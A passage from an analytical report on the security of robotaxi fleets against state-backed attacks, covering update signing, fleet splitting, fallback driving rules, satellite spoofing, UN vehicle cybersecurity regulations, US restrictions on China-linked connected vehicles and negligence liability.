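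Strict limits also mean that people have to retrieve more stuck cars. Tesla can drive a stuck car remotely at up to 10 mph, which avoids waiting for a first responder or an employee, but Aurora rules out remote driving. Aurora's choice seems better for a company worried about state attacks, because an attacker who took over remote driving could injure a pedestrian even at 10 mph, though the company then has to pay for enough retrieval crews.

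Command limits don't help when a harmful message looks like an ordinary one. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a Waymo car asked a remote agent whether a stopped school bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car passed the bus. The agent had sent a permitted type of advice, and the car had remained in control. An intruder posing as an agent could mislead cars in the same way, but only those that ask for help. Experts cited in SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* therefore want companies to protect advice channels as carefully as direct controls.

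Broad assurances that driving controls are isolated from outside access deserve some skepticism. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that the company's driving controls sit in a layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle", as quoted in Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026). He also said that nobody had ever taken control of Tesla's vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress ‘no one has ever’ taken control* (2026) disputes this second claim because a hacker once gained control of the entire fleet.

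That hacker was Jason Hughes, who in 2017 found a way into the server that communicated with Tesla's cars. From North Carolina, he made a car in California move by using the feature that lets owners summon their cars. He reported the flaw, and Tesla fixed it. The server was already allowed to send a car a request to move, so Hughes didn't have to defeat the isolation of the brakes and steering. Seven weeks after Moravy's testimony, Tesla confirmed in its letter that remote staff can drive its robotaxis. Tesla could reply that the car's own software has to grant that access. A regulator would still learn more from a full list of the requests a car accepts than from a promise that its controls are isolated.

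Software updates need separate protection, because an update can remove every one of these limits.

### Protecting updates from a thief and an insider

A thief who has copied one signing key still has to get into the back end unnoticed, whereas an employee who secretly works for a foreign state already has a valid account, knows the procedures and can wait.

| Protection | Against a thief with one key | Against an insider working for a state |
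|---|---|---|
| One signature | None | None if the insider can sign, or can alter software before others sign it |
| Signatures from two people | Strong if the car checks both | Good against one person, unless the second signer approves without looking |
| Staged release | Limits how many cars are hit at first | Weak if hidden code waits until every car has it |
| Rollback | Helps to repair cars afterwards | The same, unless the insider has sabotaged the rollback as well |

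According to Tesla North's *Tesla to Senate* (2026), Tesla's Moravy testified that two people must sign off with individual keys before the company approves new vehicle software. It is unclear from his description whether each car verifies both signatures. If it does, a thief needs both keys to sign software that the car will accept. But if a company server counts the approvals and then signs with a single master key, a thief needs only a copy of that key.

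A second signer is a weak safeguard against an insider if the signer approves dozens of updates a month without reading the code. One remedy is for two teams to build the software separately from the same source code and compare the results. A difference would expose tampering during the build, which SolarWinds missed, but not malicious instructions in the source code itself, which reviewers have to find by reading it. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. A contributor had spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust before adding it. Many researchers suspect a state was responsible, but no government has publicly attributed the operation.

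In a staged release, the example company might update 10 cars, then 100, then the rest, checking for problems at each step. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike skipped this process and accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update. But staging only catches harm that appears quickly. The malicious SolarWinds code stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, longer than most companies would want to delay a security fix.

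Companies therefore keep a faster route for urgent updates, which an intruder would choose. Urgent updates should require more signers than normal ones, even though finding them at night is inconvenient. The cars must also enforce the waiting period themselves, because an intruder who controls the back end could put every car in the first stage.

A car that supports rollback keeps its previous software in separate storage and can return to it. This works after a malicious update only if a small startup program controls the process and updates cannot change that program. The car must also refuse very old versions, or an attacker could reinstall one with a known flaw. Rollback can get a fleet running again, but it does not prevent injuries that happen before then.

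### Splitting the fleet

Any of these protections could fail, so the company can also limit how many cars one break-in reaches by dividing the fleet into groups, each with its own signing keys, servers and administrators.

The traffic formula shows why this helps more than one might expect. Six disabled cars per kilometer in each lane gave a two-lane road a 64% chance of being blocked. With three per lane, only nine pairs of cars could block it, instead of 36:

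$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.0278)^{9} \approx 22\%$$

Halving the number of disabled cars cuts the chance of a blockage by about two thirds. On a three-lane road, the chance falls from about 15% to 2%.

The table applies this to the example fleet at the evening peak, when half of the 800 active cars are on 100 km of downtown lanes. In this scenario, an attacker stops one group, the company has mixed the groups evenly across the city, and 40 crews each clear two cars an hour.

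| Number of groups | Cars stopped | Chance that a given kilometer of two-lane downtown road is blocked | Time to retrieve the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 36% | 10 hours |
| 2 | 400 | 11% | 5 hours |
| 4 | 200 | 3% | 2.5 hours |

The groups need to be mixed evenly across the city. If the company made downtown one group and the suburbs another, an attack on the downtown group would stop all 400 cars there, and the chance of a blockage would still be 36%. Companies may be tempted to group cars by district because it simplifies depots and staffing.

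Splitting a fleet into two groups makes blockages rarer, even though it gives an attacker two targets. At worst, each group is as likely to be attacked as the undivided fleet would be. Attacks then come twice as often and each stops half as many cars, so the total number of stopped cars over the years does not change. But two 11% chances of a blockage add up to far less than one 36% chance. However, unless splitting also makes attacks harder, it does not help an ambulance that meets a single stopped car in a narrow street.

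The company also has to pay for duplicate servers and administrators, and every update takes more work. It will want one dispatch system that covers all the cars, because otherwise a passenger might wait for a distant car while one from another group is available nearby. That system can assign trips to every group, provided it cannot send the cars software or requests to stop.

Separate servers do not make groups independent if both can fail for the same reason. The groups may share:

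- driving software with the same flaw
- a login system through which staff reach both sets of servers
- a build system that produces updates for both
- a mobile network or modem supplier
- a cloud region, or the pool of remote assistants

If half of all successful attacks came through something the two groups shared, the chance of a blockage after an attack would be about 23% instead of 11%. An analyst can look for shared weaknesses by trying to name one account, key, building or supplier whose loss would stop both groups. Some overlap is unavoidable because few companies could afford to develop two different driving systems and prove that both are safe.

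Vivek and colleagues suggested dividing a city's connected vehicles among many separate networks. In their model of Manhattan, if 20 networks each served 5% of connected vehicles, a hack of one network would have less than a 10% chance of fragmenting the streets. No single company can arrange this, and a city that tried would have to find out which cloud providers and modem makers its robotaxi companies share, which the companies may be reluctant to say.

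### Stopping, pulling over or finishing the trip

A car also needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact or detects a possible intrusion. The minimal risk condition it is designed to reach, such as stopping in its lane or pulling over to the curb, determines whether a group of stopped cars blocks traffic.

| Response | What it avoids | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Driving on with software that may be faulty | Blocked roads, rear-end crashes, passengers stranded in traffic |
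| Pull over | Most blocked lanes | Hundreds of cars may compete for little curb space |
| Finish the trip offline | Stranded passengers; an easy way to stop the fleet by jamming its phone link | The company cannot recall a car whose software an attacker has changed |

Stopping when in doubt helps the company's crash record, because a stationary car rarely hits anyone. But it also delays buses and ambulances, which crash statistics do not show. In 2019, Vivek and colleagues noted this conflict in security software that puts a compromised car into a "safe mode" and stops it, which makes collisions less likely but worsens congestion. Attackers could also exploit a sensitive alarm by setting it off in every car to stop the fleet.

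A car's response should therefore depend on what has gone wrong. Finding that its driving software no longer matches a valid signature is a good reason to stop at the first safe place, but losing its phone signal alone is not, because tunnels and overloaded networks cause that every day.

One workable compromise is a permission to drive that expires. The back end renews it every few minutes, and a car that loses contact may keep driving for up to 30 minutes, which is enough to finish most city trips and reach a parking place stored in its map. If the company discovers an intrusion, it can stop renewing the permission, and every car whose software still obeys the rule will be parked within half an hour. The 30-minute limit is a judgment, since a longer period helps passengers but also lets a compromised car keep driving for longer.

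If nine in ten of the example fleet's 800 cars got out of the traffic lanes this way, 80 would remain. The chance of a blocked downtown kilometer would fall from 36% to less than 1%, and the 40 crews could clear the remaining cars in an hour. This would probably help the city more than splitting the fleet, and the company could do both. In Wuhan, getting cars out of the lanes would also have spared passengers a wait on an elevated road. The company would need the city's help because hundreds of empty cars would have to park somewhere legal.

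Companies already use parts of this approach. Zoox told Markey that its cars can pull over without a connection and that it reduces the number of cars in service when its remote staff are overstretched. A similar rule might have eased the jam in San Francisco.

### Finding the way without satellites

Splitting the fleet does nothing against jammed or false satellite signals, so each car needs other ways to know where it is.

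A car can track its movement from a known starting point using wheel sensors, which count rotations, and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and turning. But the errors accumulate, and an error of 1% amounts to 10 m after a kilometer, or about three lane widths. Matching lidar and camera readings to the stored map corrects the drift. Waymo says its cars have two inertial systems that cross-check each other and can take over from one another.

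This equipment raises the price of each car, and the company has to keep its maps current. Matching works poorly in heavy snow, after major roadworks and on roads with few landmarks. Cars also receive the maps through the back end, so an intruder there could interfere with their main defense against satellite attacks.

Robotaxi companies have published little about how their cars perform when satellite navigation is jammed. Their performance in tunnels is a fair substitute for that evidence, since cars lose the signal there too. False signals are more dangerous than jamming because the car may not detect the problem. In 2019 the security firm Regulus, which sells protection against such signals, sent false positions to a Tesla Model 3 using its driver-assistance system, and the car turned off the highway in the wrong place. The car had no lidar and relied on satellites for navigation.

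Lidar alone does not protect a car against false satellite positions. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested positioning software from Baidu's Apollo project that combines satellite, lidar and inertial readings. They fed it recordings from real drives and added false satellite positions. With up to two minutes of interference, the most effective attack settings would have pushed the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into a lane for oncoming traffic in at least 91%. When the lidar match was less certain, the software gave the satellite position more weight, and the error grew.

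These were simulations, and the attack would be hard to scale to a fleet because the attacker would have to follow each target car closely. The result is still a good reason to limit how far a satellite reading can move the car's estimate of its position. If the satellite readings do not match the map and the wheel sensors for more than a few seconds, the car should ignore the satellite readings and report the mismatch.

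### What UN Regulations 155 and 156 require

Two United Nations regulations make some of this work compulsory in countries that apply them, including European Union members. One of them, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), covers cybersecurity. According to Resillion's *What is UN 155?*, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Aledhari and colleagues overlooked it when they wrote in 2025 that no specific regulations mandated cybersecurity for connected automated vehicles.

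A national approval authority, or a technical service working for it, checks compliance in two steps. It first assesses how the manufacturer manages cybersecurity and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It then examines each vehicle type, meaning each design rather than each car. The manufacturer must show an "exhaustive" risk assessment and "proportionate" protections. Inspectors review the documents and test a sample of those protections on a vehicle. Manufacturers must also report on new attacks at least once a year, and the authority can withdraw the certificate if the reporting or response is inadequate.

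These checks may be more thorough in some countries than in others. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022), for example, sets out its own criteria for on-site audits and vehicle tests. Before granting its first approval, each authority has to share its methods with the others, which can comment on them.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which covers software updates, requires manufacturers to record the purpose of each update, the systems it may affect, and confirmation that it passed its tests. Its duties for wireless updates include protecting the delivery mechanism and carrying out the update safely, according to Intecs Solutions (2021), an Italian engineering company. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, adds that the car must be able to restore its previous software if an update fails. That rule may never apply to a malicious update, which is designed to install successfully.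 The regulation does not require two signers or a staged release. Governments were revising it in September 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025).

For robotaxi fleets, the larger gap is that Regulation No. 155 may place no direct duty on an operator that buys approved cars and runs them from its own back end. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under the regulation, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority. The regulation also does not limit how many cars one server can command.

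### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The United States and China apply neither regulation, though China has its own mandatory cybersecurity standard for new models from January 2026. Blumenthal and Csernatoni explain that American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, whereas Europe and much of Asia require approval in advance. No federal vehicle safety standard covers cybersecurity. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes voluntary best practices, last updated in 2022. Once cars are on the road, NHTSA can order a recall if a security flaw amounts to a safety defect.

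The federal government has no standards for remote assistance either, according to Senator Edward J. Markey's office. California fills part of the gap by requiring companies to certify that their driverless cars can detect and respond to cyberattacks in line with industry practice.

Some companies submit to outside checks voluntarily. Waymo (2025) published the results of independent audits of its safety case, the structured argument that its cars are safe enough, and of its remote assistance program. Waymo told Markey that the second audit covered cybersecurity and included a visit of several days to a remote assistance center. Most of its competitors have done less. But unlike a European manufacturer seeking approval, a company that commissions an audit can decide its scope and whether to publish the result.

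Waymo and Tesla asked Congress in February 2026 to set federal safety standards, partly because state rules differ, The Washington Times (2026) reported. A single standard would also make it easier to compare their security claims.

### Whether a taxi company should have to withstand a state

None of these rules requires a vehicle or fleet to resist an attack by a state. Regulation No. 155 lists methods of attack, including abuse of access by staff and attacks that shut down back-end servers, but it does not specify what attacker capabilities manufacturers must plan for. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, so they cannot rule out states entirely. In practice, the manufacturer and the inspector decide what level of protection is "proportionate".

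Under the testing rule, inspectors concentrate on risks that the manufacturer has rated high. The theft of a signing key gets only 2 out of 5 on the standard rating, so an inspector may well test something else.

Regulators have good reasons not to require a private firm to keep out a foreign intelligence service, which can buy unknown software flaws, recruit employees and try again for years after each failure. If they insisted on full protection, they could approve no fleets, or only those owned by the largest technology companies. Keeping the cars off the road would also leave more people injured, if Waymo's own figure is even roughly right. The company reports 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas, over its first 127 million driverless miles.

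American nuclear law offers a precedent for not requiring private firms to defend against attacks by foreign states. Reactor operators must defend against a specified level of attack, but under a 1967 rule they need not design their plants to withstand an attack by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government, because defending against such enemies is the government's job.

The comparison with a reactor is weaker than it seems, because soldiers can defend a reactor but can't shield a taxi company's update server from foreign hackers. The company also chose to connect 1,000 cars to one back end, and it keeps the savings. Splitting the fleet and getting cars out of traffic lanes would limit an attack by anyone, and only the company can build in these measures.

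It is better to limit the harm an attack can do than to require the company to keep every intruder out. A city could make a permit for the example fleet depend on two conditions: no single account, key or server can stop more than 200 cars, and 90% of cars leave the traffic lanes within 30 minutes of losing contact. The company could demonstrate the second by disconnecting one group of cars early on a Sunday morning, though it would lose some fares and leave a few cars stuck. This drill would not show how the fleet copes with a malicious update, so the city would also need to hire an outside team to try to get a test car to accept a harmless altered file.

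## Choosing suppliers and markets under national security rules

Rejecting altered files protects a test car against outsiders, but not against a manufacturer that can sign updates. Some governments fear that a rival state could order a carmaker or parts supplier to use that access, so they restrict the products before any attack has happened. A company can therefore lose a supplier or a market because of a conflict between states, even if its own systems are never hacked.

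### What the US Connected Vehicle Rule forbids

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issued the Connected Vehicle Rule in January 2025. BIS's *Connected Vehicles* explains that the agency acted because Chinese and Russian law requires companies to cooperate with the state's intelligence services, and either government could therefore make a carmaker or supplier hand over data or provide remote access to American cars.

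BIS first considered regulating six vehicle systems, including driver assistance and battery management, according to its *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). Companies objected that this was too broad, and the agency settled on two. The rule covers both hardware and software for the connectivity system, through which a car communicates with the outside world, but only software for the automated driving system.

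| What the rule restricts | What this includes | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity and automated driving software from companies with a Chinese or Russian link | Applications and system software that run on the main processors | Model year 2027 |
| Connectivity hardware from such companies | Cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth modules, satellite links, external antennas and the chips that run them | Model year 2030, or January 1, 2029, for parts without a model year |
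| Sales of connected cars by manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control | Complete cars, even if the covered parts come from elsewhere | Model year 2027 |

The ownership test has no fixed percentage. A company has a Chinese link if it is headquartered in China or organized under Chinese law. It also has one if someone in China can decide important matters for it through a majority or dominant minority of the votes, board seats or a contract. A Western supplier's subsidiary in Shanghai therefore counts, so an operator has to check where a supplier writes its software as well as who owns it.

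The rule does not cover firmware (software that directly controls a single hardware device) or most open-source software. It also excludes vehicles over 10,000 pounds, which include most city buses and heavy trucks. Thompson Hine's *BIS Publishes Final Rule Prohibiting the Sale and Importation of Connected Vehicles* (2025) reports that BIS found the commercial vehicle supply chain too complex to include and planned a separate rule.

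Software from before March 17, 2026, is also exempt, provided that no company under Chinese or Russian control alters it after that date. This spares carmakers from rewriting years of code. But if a Chinese supplier wrote the code, that supplier can no longer fix it without ending the exemption, so someone else has to find and repair its flaws. An operator that buys a car with such code should ask who is responsible for those repairs.

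### Declarations and authorizations

A manufacturer or importer whose cars contain covered software must send BIS a declaration at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year, according to DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026). The company must certify that the software has no Chinese or Russian link, that it has investigated its suppliers, and that it holds the evidence. The 2024 proposal would have also required a full list of components and the outside addresses their hardware contacts, but the final rule cut this back and added record-keeping duties. Carmakers had worried about having to make suppliers reveal trade secrets, International Trade Today (2024) reported. But the change means that BIS relies heavily on companies' own statements unless it asks for their records.

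A company that wants to do something the rule forbids can apply for a specific authorization. It must describe the software, assess the threat and propose safeguards, and it may not sell the car while it waits. BIS aims to decide within 90 days, and an authorization generally lasts at least one model year. Covington's *Commerce Department Publishes Final Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chain* (2025) notes that the agency can tailor its criteria to each applicant, which makes the outcome hard to predict from other companies' cases.

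General authorizations require no application. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, counted three by mid-2026:

- Companies may bring in cars for limited use, such as testing, display, repair or racing. On public roads, the limit is fewer than 30 days in any 12 months, which is enough to evaluate a car but too short for a pilot service.
- They may bring in cars and connectivity hardware temporarily if they then export them for sale elsewhere.
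- They may use software and hardware that BIS lists, together with the supplier, in an Approved Supplier Registry.

BIS had not yet published the registry when the firm described it. Depending on what it lists, the registry could spare a small operator a lot of investigation.

### Three companies with ties to Geely

Geely, a Chinese car group, has links to three companies that the rule has treated very differently.

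| Company | Link to Geely | Where it builds or finishes cars | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Cars | Geely is the majority owner | Several countries, including a plant in South Carolina | BIS granted an authorization in May 2026 |
| Polestar | Geely is the majority owner | Partly in Volvo's plants, including the one in South Carolina | BIS refused an authorization from model year 2027 |
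| Waymo | It buys basic vehicles from Zeekr, a Geely brand | Zeekr builds them in China; Waymo finishes them in Arizona | It says that its cars comply with the rule |

Polestar, a Swedish electric car maker, announced the refusal on June 25, 2026. It can still sell its remaining stock and will keep servicing customers' cars, according to Fox Business' *Polestar banned from US market under rule targeting China-linked connected vehicles*. Automotive Logistics' *US Department of Commerce denies Polestar authorisation under Connected Vehicle Rule* reported that the United States accounted for 6% of Polestar's retail sales in the first quarter of 2026, while Europe accounted for almost 80%. A company with most of its customers in the United States might not have survived the same decision.

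Building cars in South Carolina was not enough to get Polestar authorized, because the test concerns who controls the manufacturer. Volvo has the same majority owner but received its authorization a month earlier, and BIS has not publicly explained the difference. Volvo may have offered better safeguards, or its larger American business may have helped, but these are guesses. Polestar had plenty of warning, since International Trade Today named it among the most exposed companies 20 months before the refusal.

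Waymo's case depends on what is in the car when it reaches the United States. The company told the Commerce Department in 2024 that Geely supplies "base vehicles" without telematics, according to *Waymo Finds Way Around US Restrictions* (2025), a repost of a WIRED article. Gizmodo's *Waymo Is Bringing Chinese EVs to American Streets* adds that the vehicles arrive without sensors, driving computers or automated driving technology. Waymo installs its own at a factory in Mesa, Arizona, and calls the finished robotaxi the Ojai.

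At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, challenged Waymo about Zeekr and accused Waymo of bypassing the rule, according to SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). Waymo's safety chief, Peña, used the hearing mainly to ask for a national law on driverless vehicles. In *Written Testimony* (2026), Peña also briefly supported the rule for banning Chinese driving software and warned about Chinese competitors, but did not mention Zeekr. The rule helps Waymo by keeping those competitors out.

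The rule restricts connectivity and driving software. Waymo says it removes the connectivity and writes the driving software itself, which is roughly what BIS wanted, so "bypassing" is a harsh word for it. In *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?*, Fix (2026) asks a better question about who checks Waymo's account. BIS does not appear to have published a ruling on these cars, although a company can ask it for a formal opinion.

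An outside check should also cover the firmware that stays in the car's brake, steering and battery controllers, which falls outside the rule. Without a Zeekr modem in the car, the Chinese company has no direct way to reach that firmware once the car is in Arizona. But if a brake controller later needs a fix, and Zeekr or one of its suppliers writes it and Waymo sends it out, Chinese code will reach the whole fleet through Waymo's back end, signed by Waymo. Waymo has not said publicly how it would handle such an update.

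### The bill that would change Waymo's position

For now, the rule does not bar a car just because it was built in China. The Connected Vehicle Security Act, a bill sponsored by Moreno and the Michigan Democrat Elissa Slotkin, would bar such cars even if all their software were American. A Senate committee approved the bill unanimously in July 2026. Waymo says it supports the bill's broader aims and will comply with whatever Congress passes, according to Axios' *Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown* (2026).

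Waymo has a lot at stake in the bill. Axios cites an estimate by the research firm MoffettNathanson that the company would import 5,000 Zeekr vehicles by the end of 2026. Waymo opened service in Denver and San Diego in September with only Ojais. The bill covers imports and sales, so the cars already in those cities could probably keep running, but Waymo would need another model to replace them. It is testing the Ioniq 5, which Hyundai builds in Georgia. It could also send future Zeekr cars to markets abroad.

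The bill's ownership limit is much stricter than the existing test. *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026) reports that the bill could exclude any manufacturer in which Chinese entities together own more than 15%. Mercedes-Benz has two Chinese shareholders, each with a stake below 10%, whose combined holdings could exceed the limit, in which case the company could ask for a waiver. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee, called the text "overly broad" and expected it to change substantially before it could become law.

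### Norwegian buses and European military sites

European governments have mostly restricted where Chinese cars may go and have not restricted their sale. Chinese carmakers sold about 810,000 vehicles in Europe in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024, according to *Smartphones on wheels*, a report by the Warsaw research institute OSW.

In the best-known European test, Oslo's public transport authority, Ruter, examined two electric buses in 2025, one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. The test took place inside a mountain, where outside signals could not interfere. Ruter found that Yutong could access its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, and that this access included the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter reported no misuse,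 and Yutong said it followed local law and used the data for maintenance.

The comparison between the buses is weaker than headlines suggested, because the VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates. The manufacturer of a newer European bus with remote updates might have had the same power. Ruter still responded sensibly by planning stricter purchasing requirements and a delay on incoming updates, so that staff could review them before they reached the buses. The American rule would not have applied to either bus, because both weigh far more than 10,000 pounds.

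OSW also cites a Norwegian project called Lion Cage, which found that a Chinese electric car sent about 90% of its outgoing communications to China, including voice commands and location data. That is a privacy concern, but a carmaker's servers are often in its home country, and the destination alone does not show how the data was used.

Armies have been more cautious. According to media reports, Israel has barred Chinese cars from its bases and withdrawn the ones senior officers used. Poland's defense ministry confirmed that it was preparing limits on Chinese vehicles at protected military sites. Some British defense institutions have tightened the rules for electric vehicles near selected sites, and the Czech cybersecurity agency has issued a formal warning that lists connected vehicles among risky products. A robotaxi operator with Chinese-built cars may need to exclude military sites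 from its service area.

The European Union has no comprehensive law on connected vehicles. Manufacturers must meet the UN regulations on cybersecurity and software updates, and the EU's Data Act limits foreign governments' access to data from connected products. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict high-risk suppliers in critical sectors, including connected and automated vehicles. The European Parliament and the member states must still approve the proposal. A company that signs a ten-year supply contract in Europe today should plan for possible restrictions on its suppliers.

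### What China demands of foreign cars

China treats foreign connected cars with much the same suspicion. Before 2024, Teslas faced informal limits on driving and parking near government buildings, military sites and some airports. In August 2023, a notice in the parking lot of Yueyang's airport read "Teslas may not enter", and staff explained that the cars could record their surroundings after the owner left. The limits remained even though Tesla had built cars in Shanghai since 2019 and kept their data in a local data center since 2021. They eased only around the time two of its models passed a Chinese data security test in April 2024.

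The test is officially voluntary. To pass, a car must, among other things, detect at least 90% of the faces and license plates in its footage and make them unrecognizable. Separately, carmakers must store important data and personal data in China, and need a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China to send it abroad. Important data includes information on traffic near military areas and the operation of charging networks, as well as personal data on more than 100,000 people.

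Maps are a particular problem for robotaxis. Under the Chinese secrecy rules that OSW quotes, a 3D model or set of street images is a state secret if it is accurate to within ten meters and continuously covers more than 25 square kilometers. A driverless car needs a map accurate to well under a meter, and a useful service area is larger than 25 square kilometers, so a foreign company's ordinary map of a Chinese city would be a state secret.

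A company that operates in both China and the United States will probably need two supply chains and two back ends. In *Car Trouble*, Rhodium Group expected carmakers to separate their Chinese and American operations this way. The duplication is expensive, but a break-in at one back end won't necessarily reach the cars in the other country.

### Do bans make fleets safer?

The case for a ban is that a manufacturer with an update link already has authorized access to its products, whereas a hacker has to break in and stay hidden. A government that can compel the manufacturer could use that link to attack on the first day of a war, and regulators who wait for proof of sabotage might not get it until then.

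Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law could in principle oblige a carmaker to assist the state. BIS relies heavily on such laws, but they are not evidence that a government has used the powers they grant. Reason's *A bill to crack down on Chinese cars could shut Mercedes-Benz out* (2026) finds little evidence of a coordinated Chinese spying campaign through cars, and no public case shows a Chinese carmaker sabotaging vehicles on its government's orders. Sabotage would also do China serious harm, since buyers abroad would stop trusting its cars. That gives China some reason for restraint in peacetime, but much less in a war over Taiwan.

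BIS has better evidence about China's intentions. It points out that China has placed malware in the networks of American critical infrastructure, which suggests that China wants to be able to disrupt civilian services in a crisis. But the hackers did not need a Chinese supplier to get in, so the same evidence is also a reason not to rely on a ban.

A ban also doesn't fix flaws in the products that remain. The Jeep that researchers took over in 2015 was American, and so was SolarWinds. In 2025, researchers published 13 flaws in Mercedes-Benz vehicles, which the company then addressed. Using an approved supplier can even create a new kind of risk, as it did for Aliquippa's water authority when hackers attacked its Israeli-made controller. If a company replaces a competent Chinese supplier with a careless one from a friendly country, its cars may become easier to attack.

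The obvious alternative is to inspect the car's software, but the next update can change what the software does. Even a perfect inspection of Ruter's bus would have been out of date after Yutong's next release. A company can inspect every update before it goes out, but many suppliers deliver software only in a form that people cannot easily read. Removing the supplier's direct link to the car is more dependable, because the supplier then cannot act whenever it chooses. Malicious code that was already in the car, or that came in an approved update, could still act later.

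Critics also suspect that the real motive is to protect American carmakers, and the debate over the bill gives them some evidence. Moreno, its lead sponsor, said that the country would not "commit industrial suicide". Cruz, who wants the bill narrowed, described it as an attempt to hurt Mercedes for resisting a union in Alabama. Reason concludes that the bill is more about protectionism than security.

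The 2025 rule has a good defense against the charge of protectionism. Tariffs of 100% already kept most Chinese electric cars out, so carmakers did not need a software rule for that. BIS also narrowed its list from six systems to two and authorized Volvo despite its Chinese owner. China identified the same dangers in Teslas, though it too had domestic carmakers to favor. A restriction can serve both security and trade protection, and a useful way to separate them is to check whether it targets the access that worries the government. The 2025 rule largely does, but a 15% limit on shareholders does so much less well, because a minority investor cannot send updates to a company's cars.

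A narrow ban on foreign control of update links and driving software is therefore reasonable for driverless cars that carry passengers. The case for banning a vehicle because of the factory that assembled it is weaker, as long as someone other than the operator verifies what the factory left in it.

### Buying cars for the example fleet

Suppose the example company wants to build its 1,000 robotaxis on a Chinese vehicle like the Ojai. Axios cites an estimate that the basic vehicle costs $38,000, or about $78,000 after tariffs, and the driving equipment another $20,000. The fleet would cost about $98 million, including $40 million in tariffs.

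If each car in a 1,000-car fleet lasts five years, the company has to replace 200 a year. A ban on new imports would shrink the fleet to 800 cars after one year and 600 after two, unless the company had another model ready. Getting one ready can take years. Waymo and Zeekr announced their partnership in 2021, and the public first rode in their robotaxi, the Ojai, in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026). Driving equipment that fits several vehicles should shorten the wait, but the company would still have to test the equipment in the new model.

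The company would be prudent to include perhaps 200 cars of a second model, made in a different country, from the beginning. This costs more in spare parts, training and testing, but the company still has a supplier if a government bans the other one, and a flaw in one manufacturer's brakes or batteries does not affect every car.

Before signing with either manufacturer, the company should get written answers to a few questions:

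- Which companies, including the makers of individual parts, can send anything to the car without the operator's approval?
- Who writes the firmware for the brakes, steering and battery, and in which country?
- Can the operator delay, test and refuse an update?
- Who will repair the software if a government forbids the supplier to do so?
- Will the supplier let an outside laboratory take a car apart and publish what it finds?

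Under the permit condition suggested for the example fleet, no single account, key or server could stop more than 200 cars. That condition should apply to manufacturers too. A carmaker that can update all 1,000 cars directly would violate it, whether the company is based in China or the United States.

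## Working out who is liable when a state attack injures people

Suppose the example company has split its 1,000 robotaxis into four groups, each with its own signing key. Hackers working for a foreign government take over an engineer's account, copy one group's key and send that group a false update. At 6 p.m. on a weekday, 200 cars brake hard at the same moment. The stops injure 12 people: five passengers, six people in cars that run into the robotaxis from behind, and a cyclist.

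The company builds its own driving system and fits it to vehicles it buys, as Waymo does, so the law may treat it as both manufacturer and operator. A year before the attack, its engineers proposed that each car check two signatures before installing an update. Managers postponed the change because it would have cost $400,000 a year. The government takes eight months to name the state behind the attack, about as long as Britain and the United States took to attribute NotPetya.

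The robotaxi company is the obvious defendant, though the injured people could also sue the carmaker, the software suppliers or the drivers who were following too closely. The company's chances in court depend heavily on the country.

### Negligence and the price of a second signature

In the United States, these claims fall mostly under state law. To prove negligence, an injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury. The company plainly owes a duty to its passengers, and it would struggle to argue that it owes none to other people on the road.

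Whether it took reasonable care is harder to settle. Many American courts draw on a test from a 1947 ruling by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost is less than the harm the precaution could be expected to prevent:

$$B < P \times L$$

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. The table applies the test to the second signature, using the earlier estimates for an attack that crashes the example fleet. It values a death at $13 million, close to the figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and assumes that the second signature would stop half of these attacks.

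| Input or result | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such an attack in a given year | 0.002% | 0.5% |
| Deaths if it happens | 8 | 160 |
| Loss | $104 million | $2.1 billion |
| Expected loss per year | About $2,000 | About $10 million |
| **Expected loss that the second signature prevents** | **About $1,000** | **About $5 million** |

The second signature would have cost $400,000 a year, so skipping it was careless if the high estimate is right and reasonable if the low one is. Each side's expert would choose the estimate that helps their case. In a year when the home state is at war, the range in the last row rises to between about $10,000 and $21 million. Managers who postpone a precaution in peacetime should therefore reconsider it when a conflict starts, and record that they did.

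The calculation includes all the harm the company should have foreseen, because the test applies to the decision the company made before the attack. If a court counted only the 12 injuries, at perhaps $500,000 each, the expected loss would be at most $30,000 a year and the company would win easily.

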